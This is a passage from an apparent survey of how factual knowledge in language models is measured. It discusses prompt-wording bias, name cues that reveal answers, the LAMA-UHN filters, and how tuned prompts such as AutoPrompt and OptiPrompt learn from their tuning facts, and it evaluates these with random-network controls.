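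Comparing individual questions gives a more moderate picture of BERT. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, recorded the rank of the correct answer with the subject shown and with it hidden. For hand-written prompts, the two ranks had a correlation of 0.26, so the rank with the subject hidden accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other. Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *UniArk*, made the same comparison and got 0.32. For P-tuning, which replaces the words of a prompt with vectors tuned on other facts, the two papers report 0.43 and 0.71. Tuned prompts therefore influence the answers much more than hand-written ones do, though the papers disagree about how much more.

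For tuned prompts, both papers found a higher correlation on questions that the model got wrong. One would also expect this from a model that has stored some facts and relies on the prompt's wording for the others.

Bias from the wording can also make a model look reliable. In *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested BERT and two similar models trained on biomedical papers. All three models' predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with their prompt-only distributions. The best model kept returning "headache" and "pain" when asked for the symptoms of different diseases. Sung and colleagues then replaced drugs and diseases with synonyms, such as "joint inflammation" for "arthritis". BERT's accuracy varied least, but it was also the most biased towards its prompts. Its accuracy was stable because its predictions depended little on the subject,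 so agreement across synonyms is weak evidence of knowledge unless the answers also change from one subject to the next.

### Why some wordings score better

Cao and colleagues' third finding concerns attempts to raise LAMA scores with better prompts. They compared the hand-written prompts with prompts mined from text and prompts that an algorithm had searched for. For each set they calculated how far the prompt-only distribution lay from the answer prior, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

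D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_o P(o) log [P(o) / Q(o)]

Here P is the answer prior of the test set and Q is the prompt-only distribution. The divergence is zero when the two are the same, and it grows quickly when Q assigns almost no probability to an answer that is common in the test set. Suppose 80% of the answers are Paris and 20% are London. The divergence (with natural logarithms) is 0 for a prompt that favours the two cities 80 to 20, 0.19 for one that splits its probability evenly between them, and 3.19 for one that gives Paris 1% and London 99%.

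Prompts with a smaller divergence scored higher. BERT-large's accuracy was 30.4% with the hand-written prompts, 39.5% with the mined ones and 40.4% with the searched ones, and the divergences were 12.3, 10.4 and 10.3. Individual relations show how this happens:

| Relation | Prompt (x is the subject, y the answer) | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work location | x used to work in y | 11.0% | 19.1 |
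| Work location | x was born in y | 40.3% | 2.2 |
| Citizenship | x is y citizen | 0.0% | 24.7 |
| Citizenship | x returned to y | 43.6% | 6.3 |
| Instance of | x is a y | 30.2% | 23.0 |
| Instance of | x is a small y | 52.6% | 14.0 |

On questions about where people worked, the prompt "x was born in y" gives almost four times the accuracy of the prompt that mentions work. Cao and colleagues conclude that prompts with higher accuracy fit the test answers more closely but don't retrieve facts any better.

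This explanation is probably incomplete, because the KL divergence is also large when a prompt suggests the wrong type of answer. BERT can reasonably complete "used to work in" with an industry such as advertising, and the word "a" fits the blank in "x is y citizen". A prompt that makes it clear that the answer is a city or a country will have a smaller divergence and a higher score. This improvement is legitimate, since it removes errors unrelated to whether the model has stored the fact.

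Xu and colleagues gave BERT-large a list of answers of the right type, which helps to separate the two explanations. In Cao and colleagues' open-vocabulary test, the searched prompts beat the hand-written ones by 10 points on LAMA. With the list, their advantage on LAMA was 4.8 points (43.5% against 38.7%), and on WIKI-UNI they did slightly worse than the hand-written prompts (21.2% against 22.6%). So about half of their original advantage seems to have come from getting the answer type right, and the rest from matching LAMA's uneven answers.

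### Subtracting the prompt's preference

If the wording favours an answer regardless of the subject, an experimenter can try to remove that preference before reading the model's answer. Xu and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Ask the question with its subject and record the model's final internal representation at the blank, a list of numbers from which it calculates the probability of each word.
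2. Ask the prompt-only query and record the same representation.
3. Subtract the second representation from the first.
4. Convert the difference into a score for each word and choose the highest-scoring word from a list of answers of the right type.

The last conversion is linear, apart from a fixed offset for each word in some models. Subtracting the representations therefore ranks the answers by the ratio q(o | s, t) / q(o | t), where s is the subject. The method picks the answer whose probability rises by the largest factor when the subject appears. Suppose "Christian" has a probability of 90% with the subject hidden and 60% when the question names Albanians, while "Muslim" goes from 5% to 30%. "Christian" is still more probable, but its ratio is 0.67 and the ratio for "Muslim" is 6, so the method picks "Muslim". BERT-base's answer to this question did change from "Christian" to "Muslim"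 in the experiment, but these probabilities are invented except for the 90%.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, use a similar ratio to score single facts. They divide the probability of the correct answer given the subject and relation by its average probability when the subject is replaced with many others. They calculate a second ratio by replacing the relation and keeping the subject, then take the geometric mean of the two. This can detect a weakly stored fact that accuracy misses. If the subject raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1% to 10%, the subject ratio is 100, even if another answer still ranks first. But a French-sounding name would also raise the ratio for "French", so a high value doesn't prove that the model has stored the fact.

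Subtraction lowered accuracy on LAMA and raised it on WIKI-UNI for every model and type of prompt that Xu and colleagues tested:

| Model and prompts | LAMA, before | LAMA, after | WIKI-UNI, before | WIKI-UNI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, hand-written | 37.1% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| BERT-base, tuned vectors | 49.7% | 34.1% | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, hand-written | 51.9% | 48.4% | 27.5% | 31.9% |

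On LAMA, the tuned prompts' lead over the hand-written ones shrank from 12.6 points to 1.7. Xu and colleagues interpret the losses on LAMA as lucky answers being removed, and the gains on WIKI-UNI as better retrieval.

The ratio itself should produce both changes. By Bayes' rule, ranking answers by q(o | s, t) / q(o | t) is the same as ranking them as if all were equally common before the subject is named. Answers are equally common in WIKI-UNI by design, but not in LAMA. Using the ratio should therefore help a model with partial information about its subjects on WIKI-UNI and hurt it on LAMA, whatever that information is.

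Some of the answers lost on LAMA may be facts the model had stored. For example, if a model has stored that a group is Christian, its probability for "Christian" might rise only from 90% to 95% when the group is named. That is a ratio of 1.06, so a rare religion whose probability rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, a ratio of 3, would replace the correct answer.

Xu and colleagues tested their interpretation by removing every LAMA fact whose answer was among the prompt's favourites. When they excluded answers among the 32 strongest favourites, just under half of the facts remained for most prompts, and subtraction improved accuracy by as much as 10.8 points. But any method that steers a model away from its favourites will do well on a test in which they are never correct, even if it also discards stored facts with popular answers.

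The gains on WIKI-UNI are better evidence that the model had some relevant information. If a model ignored its subjects, the two representations would be the same and subtraction would leave nothing to rank the answers by. It is less clear whether the information is the fact itself. After subtraction, BERT-base's answer for the playing position of the Soviet ice hockey player Vladislav Tretiak changed from "midfielder" to the correct "goaltender". A model could make the same change by associating Russian names with ice hockey, which has goaltenders but no midfielders. BERT-base's answer for the developer of the image format Digital Negative also changed, from Intel to Adobe. The format's name is less of a clue, so recall is a more likely explanation there.

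### Training prompts to be neutral

Wang and colleagues try to prevent the bias during prompt tuning. Their method, MeCoD, starts with an existing technique such as P-tuning, which adjusts the prompt's vectors on 800 training facts per relation and leaves the language model unchanged. MeCoD adds two training goals. When the subject is hidden, the prompt should give similar probabilities to all plausible answers, which a small selector picks from the model's top 300 candidates. When the subject is shown, the prompt should move the model's representation closer to the correct answer and further from the other answers the prompt favours.

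One measure of a prompt's neutrality is the entropy of the ten highest-scoring answers when the subject is hidden. This entropy is about 2.3 when all ten are equally probable and lower when a few dominate. With P-tuning on BERT-base, MeCoD raised the entropy from 1.75 to 2.14. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 50.4% on LAMA and from 22.3% to 22.9% on WIKI-UNI.

A comparison of MeCoD's parts suggests that neutrality did not cause this gain. Without the goal of equal probabilities, the entropy fell back to 1.81, close to the original bias, but accuracy on LAMA was still 50.3%. The other goal trains the prompt towards correct answers, and a prompt can learn regularities from its training facts that have little to do with what the model had stored. A one-point gain after such training is therefore weaker evidence of recall than the gains from subtraction, which involves no training.

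### Bias in newer models

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studies newer models on questions they get wrong even though an experimenter can read the correct answer from their internal states. It uses a baseline averaged over many contexts, which plays a similar role to a prompt-only query. On the Qwen3 models, this baseline favoured the model's wrong answer over the correct one in 75–85% of the failures. The bias was related to general word frequency.

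Removing the component of the model's internal state associated with word frequency rarely helped. It recovered the correct answer in 0.7–1.1% of Qwen3's failures, no more than a random change of the same size did. In other models, including Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, it recovered 1.7–5.4%, against 0.5–2.1% for the random change. The favoured answer was often wrong, but when it was weakened, the correct answer usually still had too little support to replace it. The gain from subtraction was also small, since 4 points on WIKI-UNI is only about 5% of the questions that BERT-base had been getting wrong.

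Wording still has a large effect on the scores of models trained to follow instructions. *PROOF* (2026) asks each factual question in nine controlled forms and reports that neutral rewording changed accuracy by as much as 26.5 points. The change could occur because each wording favours different answers whatever the subject, or because some wordings help the model retrieve stored facts. Asking the same questions without their subjects would help to separate these explanations.

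Averaging over wordings can reduce the problem without a prompt-only query. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) compared models' confidence in their answers with their accuracy on BEAR, the balanced test by Wiland and colleagues. With a single wording, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.45 for BERT-base and 0.11 for the much newer Qwen3.5-9B. Averaging the confidence over five wordings, counting only those that gave the chosen answer, reduced the gaps to 0.22 and 0.03. Averaging helps when different wordings favour different answers, but it would not remove a preference that all five share.

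## Names that give the answer away

Even when a test set's answers are balanced, the subject's name can point to the right one. A name cue is information in the spelling or style of a name that makes one answer likely. Sometimes the answer is part of the name, so a model can say who makes the Apple Watch by copying a word from the question. Other names only suggest the answer, as Jean suggests a French speaker. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, an early version of the E-BERT paper, point out that names carry such information because parents follow cultural customs, copyright law constrains product names, and descriptive names are practical.

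Poerner and colleagues asked BERT-base for the native language of five French-speaking actors, including Marais and Ceccaldi from the quiz. BERT got only Marais right. It got Ceccaldi wrong and answered Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. The four errors are better evidence of how BERT reached its answers than the one success, because a model that fell back on the most common answer would have given French every time, whereas BERT's answers changed with the names. Five chosen examples can't show how often this happens, so the researchers built a test set to measure it.

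### How the two filters work

The test set, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), contains the Wikidata facts and the birth and death facts left in LAMA after two filters remove the questions with helpful names.

The string filter deletes a triple if the answer appears anywhere in the subject's name, ignoring case. It removed 12% of all triples but 81% of those about manufacturers, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". It also removed 75% of triples about what something is named after (such as Christmas Island) and 73% of those about which country an institution belongs to (such as the Australian Senate).

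The person-name filter looks for subtler cues, using BERT's own associations:

1. Split the subject's name at the spaces, for example into "Jean" and "Marais".
2. Have BERT complete the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____", and do the same for "Marais". For questions about nationality or birthplace, put "country" or "city" in place of "language".
3. Delete the triple if the correct answer is among BERT's top three for either part.

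The researchers applied this rule to seven relations about people. It removed 63% of the questions about languages a person used, 58% of those about native language, 56% of those about nationality, 31% of the Wikidata questions about place of death and 23% of those about place of birth. The rule removes a question if even one part of the name matches. It removed the question about Tommy Nilsson's native language because Swedish came first for "Nilsson", although it was not in the top three for "Tommy". The rule also removes questions where the name is a weak cue. Munich came third for both "Christel" and "Bodenstein", so the rule removed the question about Christel Bodenstein's birthplace, although few people would guess Munich from that name.

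### BERT with names and without them

Poerner and colleagues scored several models on the full set, after each filter, and on the deleted questions alone:

| Model | All questions | After string filter | After both filters | Deleted questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% | 52.7% |
| BERT-large | 30.6% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 52.7% |
| BERT-base, entity vector in place of the name | 29.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
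| BERT-base, name and entity vector | 36.2% | 32.6% | 31.1% | 56.8% |

BERT-base's score fell 9 points, nearly 7 of them because of the string filter. This drop alone does not show that BERT had been relying on names, because the deleted questions might have been easier for another reason, such as better-known subjects or more common answers.

The third row of the table shows a test of this explanation. It uses Wikipedia2Vec, a method that learns one vector for each word and one for each page from Wikipedia's text and links. The researchers used the words that both systems share to fit a linear map from these vectors to the kind BERT takes as input. They then replaced each subject's name with the mapped vector for the subject's page and left BERT unchanged. BERT therefore receives information about Jean Marais but not the letters of his name. In the 6% of questions whose subject has no vector,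 it gets the name as usual.

Before filtering, BERT-base scored almost the same with names as with entity vectors. On the deleted questions, BERT with names scored 52.7%, while the version with entity vectors scored 25.9%, slightly below its average. If those questions had been easier, both versions should have scored above their averages on them, so the comparison links most of the 9-point drop to the names themselves.

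Results with entity vectors are weaker evidence of what BERT had stored, because Wikipedia2Vec learned the vectors separately and they add facts of their own. With vectors in place of names, BERT answered French for all five actors, but a rule that always gives the most common native language in LAMA would do the same. When BERT received both the name and the vector, it again answered Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, so the name outweighed a vector that had been enough for a correct answer on its own.

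Results for single relations, from the appendix to the paper, show where the comparison is strong and where it is weaker:

| Relation | Questions left | BERT-base with names | BERT-base with entity vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 191 of 982 | 85.6% → 31.4% | 41.6% → 42.9% |
| Named after | 160 of 645 | 61.6% → 5.0% | 8.8% → 10.0% |
| Native language | 415 of 977 | 72.2% → 45.8% | 85.8% → 81.9% |
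| Language used | 361 of 969 | 65.0% → 37.7% | 54.0% → 42.9% |
| Place of birth | 728 of 944 | 21.1% → 9.8% | 26.4% → 20.3% |
| Nationality | 423 of 966 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

For manufacturers, the figures imply that BERT with names got about 99% of the 791 deleted questions right. The version with entity vectors got about 41% right, which is close to its accuracy on the remaining questions.

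For birthplaces, the version with entity vectors also lost 6 points, while BERT with names lost 11. About half of BERT's loss there may therefore be unrelated to names. This is likely because BERT tends to name large cities when asked where a name is common, so the filter removes people born in Paris or Tokyo, which are easier answers for any model. The averages in the first table don't show this effect.

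A filter can also remove most of a relation's questions without changing the score, as the nationality row shows. BERT gets every nationality question wrong, with or without the filter, because LAMA's template, "____ is ____ citizen", does not lead it to name a country.

### How well newer models guess nationality from a name

BERT guesses poorly by current standards. Two studies from January 2026 tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2025, on 7,534 names in Roman letters from 99 nationalities. No nationality had more than about 80 names, so always giving the same answer would score about 1%.

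In the first study, Inoshita gave the model a name and the list of nationalities and had it rank five candidates. Its first choice was correct for 75.9% of the names, and the correct nationality was in its top three for 85.3%. Accuracy rose to 77.6% when the model reviewed its answer and fell to 70.9% when it analysed the features of the name step by step. A simple classifier that Inoshita trained on 60,277 other names, using only short sequences of letters, scored 48.1%.

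In 113 of its 1,831 errors, the model answered "British" for someone labeled English or Welsh in the data, which hardly counts as an error. Other errors show that a name reflects a family's origins better than a person's nationality. The model answered "Indian" for Santokh Singh Matharu, who is Kenyan, and "French" for Francis Zé, who is Cameroonian.

Inoshita writes that the model found the right region in 86.2% of cases even when the nationality was wrong, but the study's own counts show that this figure includes the correct nationalities. Among the wrong answers alone, 43% were in the right region, only slightly more than the 41% for XLM-RoBERTa, a smaller multilingual model trained on the task.

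The second study, *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026), infers a person's nationality from famous people with similar names. One prompt has GPT-4.1-mini list up to four real people with the same or a similar name, such as politicians and scientists, and another does the same for athletes and entertainers. The most common nationality among them becomes the answer. If the model lists nobody, which happened for 17–18% of the names, it guesses directly. This method was 81.7% accurate. In a separate comparison, removing the step that lists people cut accuracy from 81.4% to 75.0%.

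The method goes wrong when a name has more famous bearers in another country. It labeled the Algerian Riad Hammadou French and the Mexican Guillermo Cerda Chilean. Its correct answers are harder to interpret. It answered Australian for Natalie Cook and Kenyan for Matharu, where a direct method had answered American and Indian. Nothing in the spelling of "Natalie Cook" suggests Australia, so the model may have listed the same person the test asked about.

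The models likely recognized some of the people they were tested on. Both studies took the names from Park's *name2nat* dataset, which collects the titles of biographies in the English Wikipedia of June 2020, so everyone in the test has an article that the model could have read in training. The accuracies mix guessing from names with recall of people, and neither study separates the two.

The guess rate for nationality questions is therefore uncertain. The letter-based classifier cannot recall biographies, so its 48% is a reasonable low estimate, though it may be too low because the classifier was trained on few names. Park's own classifier, trained on 890,248 names, scored 55.1% on a larger test with an uneven mix of 173 nationalities. The 76% from direct prompting includes some recall, so it is probably too high for GPT-4.1-mini, although stronger models may guess better.

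The correction for guessing depends heavily on the choice of guess rate. Suppose a model scores 85% on nationality questions with a balanced mix of answers. If the guess rate is the 1% majority-answer baseline, the model has stored an estimated 85% of the facts. The estimate falls to 71% with a guess rate of 48%, and to 38% with a guess rate of 76%.

An average also hides large differences between people. Answering "Japanese" for Harumi Inoue is almost no evidence that a model knows the person's nationality, because the name suggests it. Answering "Welsh" for Jordan Williams is much stronger evidence, since GPT-4.1-mini guessed American.

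A model's confidence does not reliably distinguish such guesses from recall. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated short biographies of invented people and controlled how often a surname determined attributes such as birth city. They trained small models on the biographies, then tried to detect false answers from the models' probabilities and internal states. Some methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but most failed when the surname determined the attribute 90% of the time. The models also became less likely to answer "I don't know" about people they had never read about, and less accurate about people they had. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters all showed this pattern. Strong name cues can therefore also interfere with learning or retrieving individual facts.

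### Problems with the filters

The person-name filter relies on BERT's associations, and other models may have different ones. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave eight models a famous person's first name and checked whether they continued with the surname. For people often in the US news, GPT2-XL, trained on web pages, did so 51% of the time. Transformer-XL, trained on Wikipedia, did so 14% of the time, and GPT, trained on fiction, never did. For historical figures, the rate was 36% for Transformer-XL and 28% for GPT2-XL. A filter built with BERT could therefore keep questions that a different model can easily guess from the name.

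This objection affects only a small part of BERT's drop, because most of it came from the string filter, which uses no model. Other models also score lower on LAMA-UHN. On the Wikidata part, *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that RoBERTa's score fell from 24.7% to 17.0% and BERT's from 32.5% to 23.3%. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists six models trained with additional knowledge, each of which lost between 6 and 9 points. These figures combine the two filters, so the string filter may account for most of the losses, and they are weak evidence that other models share BERT's associations.

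An experimenter can rebuild the filter with the model under test, but few questions may remain if that model is good at guessing from names. GPT-4.1-mini had the correct nationality in its top three for 85% of Inoshita's names, so a top-three rule would delete 85% of the questions. The original filter, which used BERT's associations, deleted 56% of LAMA's nationality questions.

A more serious problem is that the filters delete facts the model may have stored, so it gets no credit for them on LAMA-UHN. The version with entity vectors answered about 89% of the deleted native-language questions correctly, compared with 92% for BERT with names. Information about the person can therefore be enough to answer most of them, although it also helps that many of the answers are French.

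The remaining people are also a biased sample, because by design their names, like Ceccaldi's, do not suggest the right answer to BERT and may suggest a wrong one. If a model has weakly stored that Ceccaldi speaks French, his surname may still lead it to answer Italian. BERT's 45.8% on the remaining native-language questions could therefore understate what it has stored, while its 72.2% on the full set probably overstates it.

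Filtering also changes the mix of questions. Poerner and colleagues average within each relation first, so the manufacturer relation keeps the same weight in the overall score after losing four fifths of its questions. However, scores on the smaller relations become noisy. BERT's 5.0% on what things are named after is eight correct answers out of 160. The answers also remain unevenly distributed. Xu and colleagues note that "jazz" is the answer to more than 70% of LAMA's genre questions, and the filters removed only 18 of the 931 genre questions.

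The subjects' fame is harder to rule out as a factor, because nobody matched the deleted and remaining subjects on how often they appear in text. Poerner and colleagues did repeat the test on only the subjects in the vocabulary of KnowBert, another model with entity vectors. That vocabulary has 470,000 entries, compared with 2.7 million for the Wikipedia2Vec vectors, so it probably leaves out many obscure subjects. BERT-base fell from 32.0% to 22.8% on this subset, almost the same drop as on the full set, which is some evidence that fame doesn't explain the drop.

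Finally, the filters miss many cues. The string filter catches the Australian Senate because "Australian" contains "Australia", but it would keep a question about the French Senate because "French" does not contain "France". It can also wrongly delete a question, such as one about the birthplace of a Jerome from Rome, because "Jerome" contains "Rome". The person-name filter covers only people, but other names are just as revealing. A film with a French title was probably made in French, yet 841 of LAMA's 856 questions about a film's original language passed both filters, and BERT-base answered 43.5% of them correctly.

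### What a correct answer shows after filtering

When a filter deletes a question, it shows that a correct answer would be weak evidence of knowledge, but not that the model guessed. Suppose, as before, that a model answers correctly 90% of the time when it has stored a fact, and that the experimenter initially puts the chance that it has at 50%. If a model that had not stored the fact would also answer correctly 90% of the time by guessing from the name, a correct answer leaves that chance at 50%. Testing whether BERT knows that Jean Marais spoke French requires a different question about him or the same question with the name changed. A later section covers changing the name.

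A correct answer to a question that passes the filters is stronger evidence that the model knows the fact, because the guess rate is usually lower. The rate can still be high, because the filters remove only questions with the cues they test for, and a model can still guess the most common answer. Saynova and colleagues therefore combine the filters with other checks when they reuse them to classify single answers.

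A wrong answer to a question that remains after filtering is ambiguous. When BERT gave Italian as Ceccaldi's language, it may have stored nothing about his language, or his surname may have outweighed what it had stored.

The same caution applies to whole scores. A large drop after filtering shows that name cues contributed to the original score, but not how many of the deleted facts the model had stored. A score that doesn't drop shows only that the model did not depend on those cues. For example, a rule that always gives the most common answer scores slightly higher after filtering, although it has stored no facts about any subject.

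## Prompts trained on other facts

A badly worded question can miss facts that a model has stored, so researchers often tune the prompt before they test. They collect a separate set of facts for the same relation, search for the prompt that gets the most of them right, and use that prompt on the test facts. The tuned prompt has adapted to hundreds of correct answers and can carry information from them into the test. Even though the model itself doesn't change, any gain may not come only from facts it had already stored.

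### Three ways to tune a prompt

Jiang and colleagues built LPAQA, a collection of prompts for LAMA's relations, in two ways. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words connecting the two. They also translated prompts into German and back to paraphrase them. For each relation, they tried up to 40 candidates on about 950 tuning facts and picked the most accurate. On questions about religion, "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than LAMA's "x is affiliated with the y religion".

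They also reported accuracy with every distinct answer weighted equally, so that French counts no more than any other language. Always giving the majority answer scores 2.2% by this measure. BERT-base gained 3 points over the best single prompt on ordinary accuracy but stayed at 22.8% on the equal-weight measure, so the gain probably came from common answers. BERT-large improved on both, from 32.3% to 39.4% on ordinary accuracy and from 25.7% to 28.1% with equal weights.

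Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, let an algorithm write the prompt:

1. Place five or seven filler tokens (words or pieces of words) between the subject and the blank.
2. Use the model's gradients to estimate which replacements for one of these tokens would most increase the probability of the correct answers to a batch of tuning facts.
3. Try the most promising replacements and keep the best one.
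4. Repeat, then choose the prompt that does best on tuning facts held back for this purpose.

The prompts AutoPrompt finds are usually unreadable. For citizenship, it found "x m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ____". AutoPrompt scored 43.3% on LAMA, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested. To keep the algorithm from writing common answers into the prompt, they barred proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the facts used for tuning.

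Trained prompts differ from ordinary rewording. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that machine-optimized prompts consist mostly of punctuation and rarer nouns, and that they are clearly distinguishable from natural text in a model's internal activity.

Zhong and colleagues dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of real tokens. BERT-base converts each token into a vector of 768 numbers before processing it, and their method, OptiPrompt, tunes those numbers directly. For each relation r, it minimises the loss

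L_r = −(1/|D_r|) Σ_(s,o) log P(o | t_r(s))

Here D_r is the set of tuning facts, and t_r(s) is the prompt with the subject s filled in. The loss is low when BERT gives the correct answers high probabilities. OptiPrompt changes only the prompt's vectors. It tunes them on 800 facts per relation and uses another 200 to check progress. It worked best when tuning started from the vectors of the words in LAMA's hand-written template. This version scored 48.6% on LAMA, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt's prompts in the same evaluation and 31.1% for the hand-written ones. On LAMA-UHN, which leaves out questions where a name hints at the answer, the scores were 38.4%, 31.3% and 21.8%, in the same order.

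Five vectors contain 3,840 adjustable numbers, almost five for each of the 800 tuning facts, so such a prompt could learn more than a better wording. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes using the number of tuned vectors a model needs as a rough measure of how much information the prompt has to supply. The number made little difference for BERT, where OptiPrompt scored 47.6% with five randomly initialised vectors and 48.1% with ten.

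### Predicting one fact from others

None of the tuning facts appear in LAMA. Researchers assumed that this would stop a prompt from learning the answers, since knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't help predict where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption with two simple rules that don't use a language model.

The first rule always gives the most common answer in the tuning facts, and it scored 17.3% on LAMA. The second is a naive Bayes classifier, which also uses the tokens in the subject's name. It gives each possible answer o the score

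score(o) = P(o | r) × Π_i P(w_i | o)

P(o | r) is the answer's share of the tuning facts, and P(w_i | o) is how often the token w_i occurs in the names of subjects with that answer. Multiplying the factors treats the tokens as independent, which is why the method is called naive. To avoid multiplying by zero when a token is new, the classifier adds one to every count:

P(w | o) = (count(o, w) + 1) / Σ_w′ (count(o, w′) + 1)

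Suppose the question is who makes the Chevrolet Impala, and that, in invented counts, Honda is the answer to 80 of the 800 tuning facts and Chevrolet to 20. All 20 Chevrolets have "Chevrolet" in their names and no Honda does, while "Impala" does not appear anywhere. Before the name is considered, the classifier's odds are 4 to 1 for Honda. After adding one, the count for the token "Chevrolet" is 21 for the answer Chevrolet and 1 for Honda. The denominators are nearly equal because adding one for each of about 21,000 vocabulary entries adds far more than the real counts, so this token favours Chevrolet by about 21 to 1. "Impala" favours neither. The combined odds are about 5 to 1 for Chevrolet, although none of the tuning facts is about the Impala.

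The naive Bayes classifier scored 24.6% on LAMA. It scored 62.0% on manufacturers, where the most common answer scored 8.9%, and 59.6% on the *member of* relation, where the most common answer scored 2.2%. On *member of*, it had apparently learned that a subject with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, usually belongs to FIFA. Poerner and colleagues' string filter would miss this cue because "FIFA" does not appear in the name. When the tuning facts contain no useful token, the classifier gives common answers. For example, it gave Honda as the maker of the SNES-CD, which LAMA attributes to Sony.

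The original assumption does hold for some relations. Naive Bayes scored 0.3% on the one-to-one relations, where almost every question has its own answer. Tuning didn't help there either, as OptiPrompt scored 59.6% and the hand-written prompts 68.0%. Zhong and colleagues suggest another reason for this, that good prompts for capitals are rare and hard to find. For place of birth, the relation in the Dante example, OptiPrompt scored 20.6% and the hand-written prompt 21.1%.

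### Tuning a prompt on a random network

To test whether prompts exploit such patterns in practice, Zhong and colleagues set all of BERT's parameters to random values and tuned prompts on this network with the same facts as before. The network had never been trained on any text, so any correct answers had to come from the tuning facts.

In a second control, they randomised only the vectors that represent tokens and kept BERT's trained layers. The trained layers can then no longer recognise a name from BERT's training. This control resembles a control task, which the next section explains, but it scrambles the inputs instead of the labels. As a further comparison, they trained the entire random network on the tuning facts instead of tuning only a prompt. These are the average accuracies on LAMA, calculated from the paper's results for each relation:

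| Part that learns from the tuning facts | All parameters random | Only token vectors random | Ordinary BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt's tokens | 0.0% | 4.0% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt's vectors | 16.6% | 20.3% | 48.6% |
| The whole network | 21.0% | 25.8% | – |

OptiPrompt thus scored 16.6%, about a third of its usual score, on a network that had stored nothing. Giving the most common answer in the tuning facts accounted for 15.9 of those points. Most of the rest came from questions about which languages people speak, where the network answered English for some people and French for others.

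With BERT's trained layers in place, OptiPrompt also used words in the names. It scored 42.8% on questions about where a law or office applies, such as the Governor of Tasmania, and only 8.0 of those points came from the most common answer. The trained layers can probably still copy a word from the question into the blank, even when its vector is random. Training the whole network gave results that support this explanation, with a score of 50.8% on what things are named after when the trained layers were kept and 1.6% without them. The second control therefore measures a general ability to copy as well as what can be learned from the tuning facts.

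AutoPrompt scores 0.0% on the fully random network, but its prompts for ordinary BERT do learn from the tuning facts. In six relations, they make BERT give the most common answer in the tuning facts more than 95% of the time. The prompt for positions that people have held is "x explorers voting municipal → consecrated ____", and BERT answers "bishop" for every subject in the test. This scores 27.2%, compared with 8.0% for the hand-written prompt, because just over a quarter of LAMA's subjects in this relation were bishops. The 19-point gain is therefore not evidence that BERT has stored anything about these people.

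The ban on proper nouns and common answers did not prevent this, since "consecrated" is neither. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that when the tuning data is unbalanced, their prompts often just raise the probability of the majority answer, and they suggest rebalancing the data. Even LPAQA's readable prompts can have this problem. Adding one word to make the prompt "has the position of a ____" raised the share of subjects for whom BERT answered "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%.

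A random network can underestimate how much a prompt learns from its tuning facts, because it lacks the word associations that ordinary BERT has. BERT associates "consecrated" with bishops, for example, so a search can find a single word that produces the answer. Training the whole network could overestimate how much the prompt learns, because a network with 110 million parameters can learn patterns that a short prompt cannot. The guess rate for a tuned prompt probably varies between relations, and neither control measures it exactly.

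### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues used these controls to divide LAMA's 34,039 facts into two groups. A fact is easy if at least one of three models trained only on the tuning facts gets it right. The three are the naive Bayes classifier and the two random versions of BERT, trained in full. All other facts are hard. The four kinds of prompt scored as follows with BERT-base:

| Facts | Hand-written | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
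|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt's lead over the hand-written prompts shrinks from 11.1 points to 2.4 on the hard facts, so most of its apparent gain in knowledge could have come from the tuning facts. OptiPrompt's lead halves, from 17.5 points to 8.7. On the easy facts, AutoPrompt leads by 26.7 points and OptiPrompt by 34.1.

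A correct answer on an easy fact is weak evidence that BERT stored the fact, but it does not show that BERT guessed. The same is true of the questions that the name filters delete. The hand-written prompts' 41.5% is somewhat stronger evidence of storage, because nobody fitted those prompts to the tuning facts, but BERT could still have used the names.

The hard group is also biased against tuned prompts. It contains few facts whose answer is the most common one in the tuning facts, because a network trained on the tuning facts usually gets such facts right. A prompt that pulls BERT towards this common answer will do badly on the hard facts, even where BERT has stored the right answer. AutoPrompt's prompt for musical instruments, which makes BERT answer "piano" almost every time, scored 87.7% on the easy facts and 0.8% on the hard ones. The hand-written prompt scored 7.5% on the hard ones,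 so the tuned prompt missed some answers that BERT could give.

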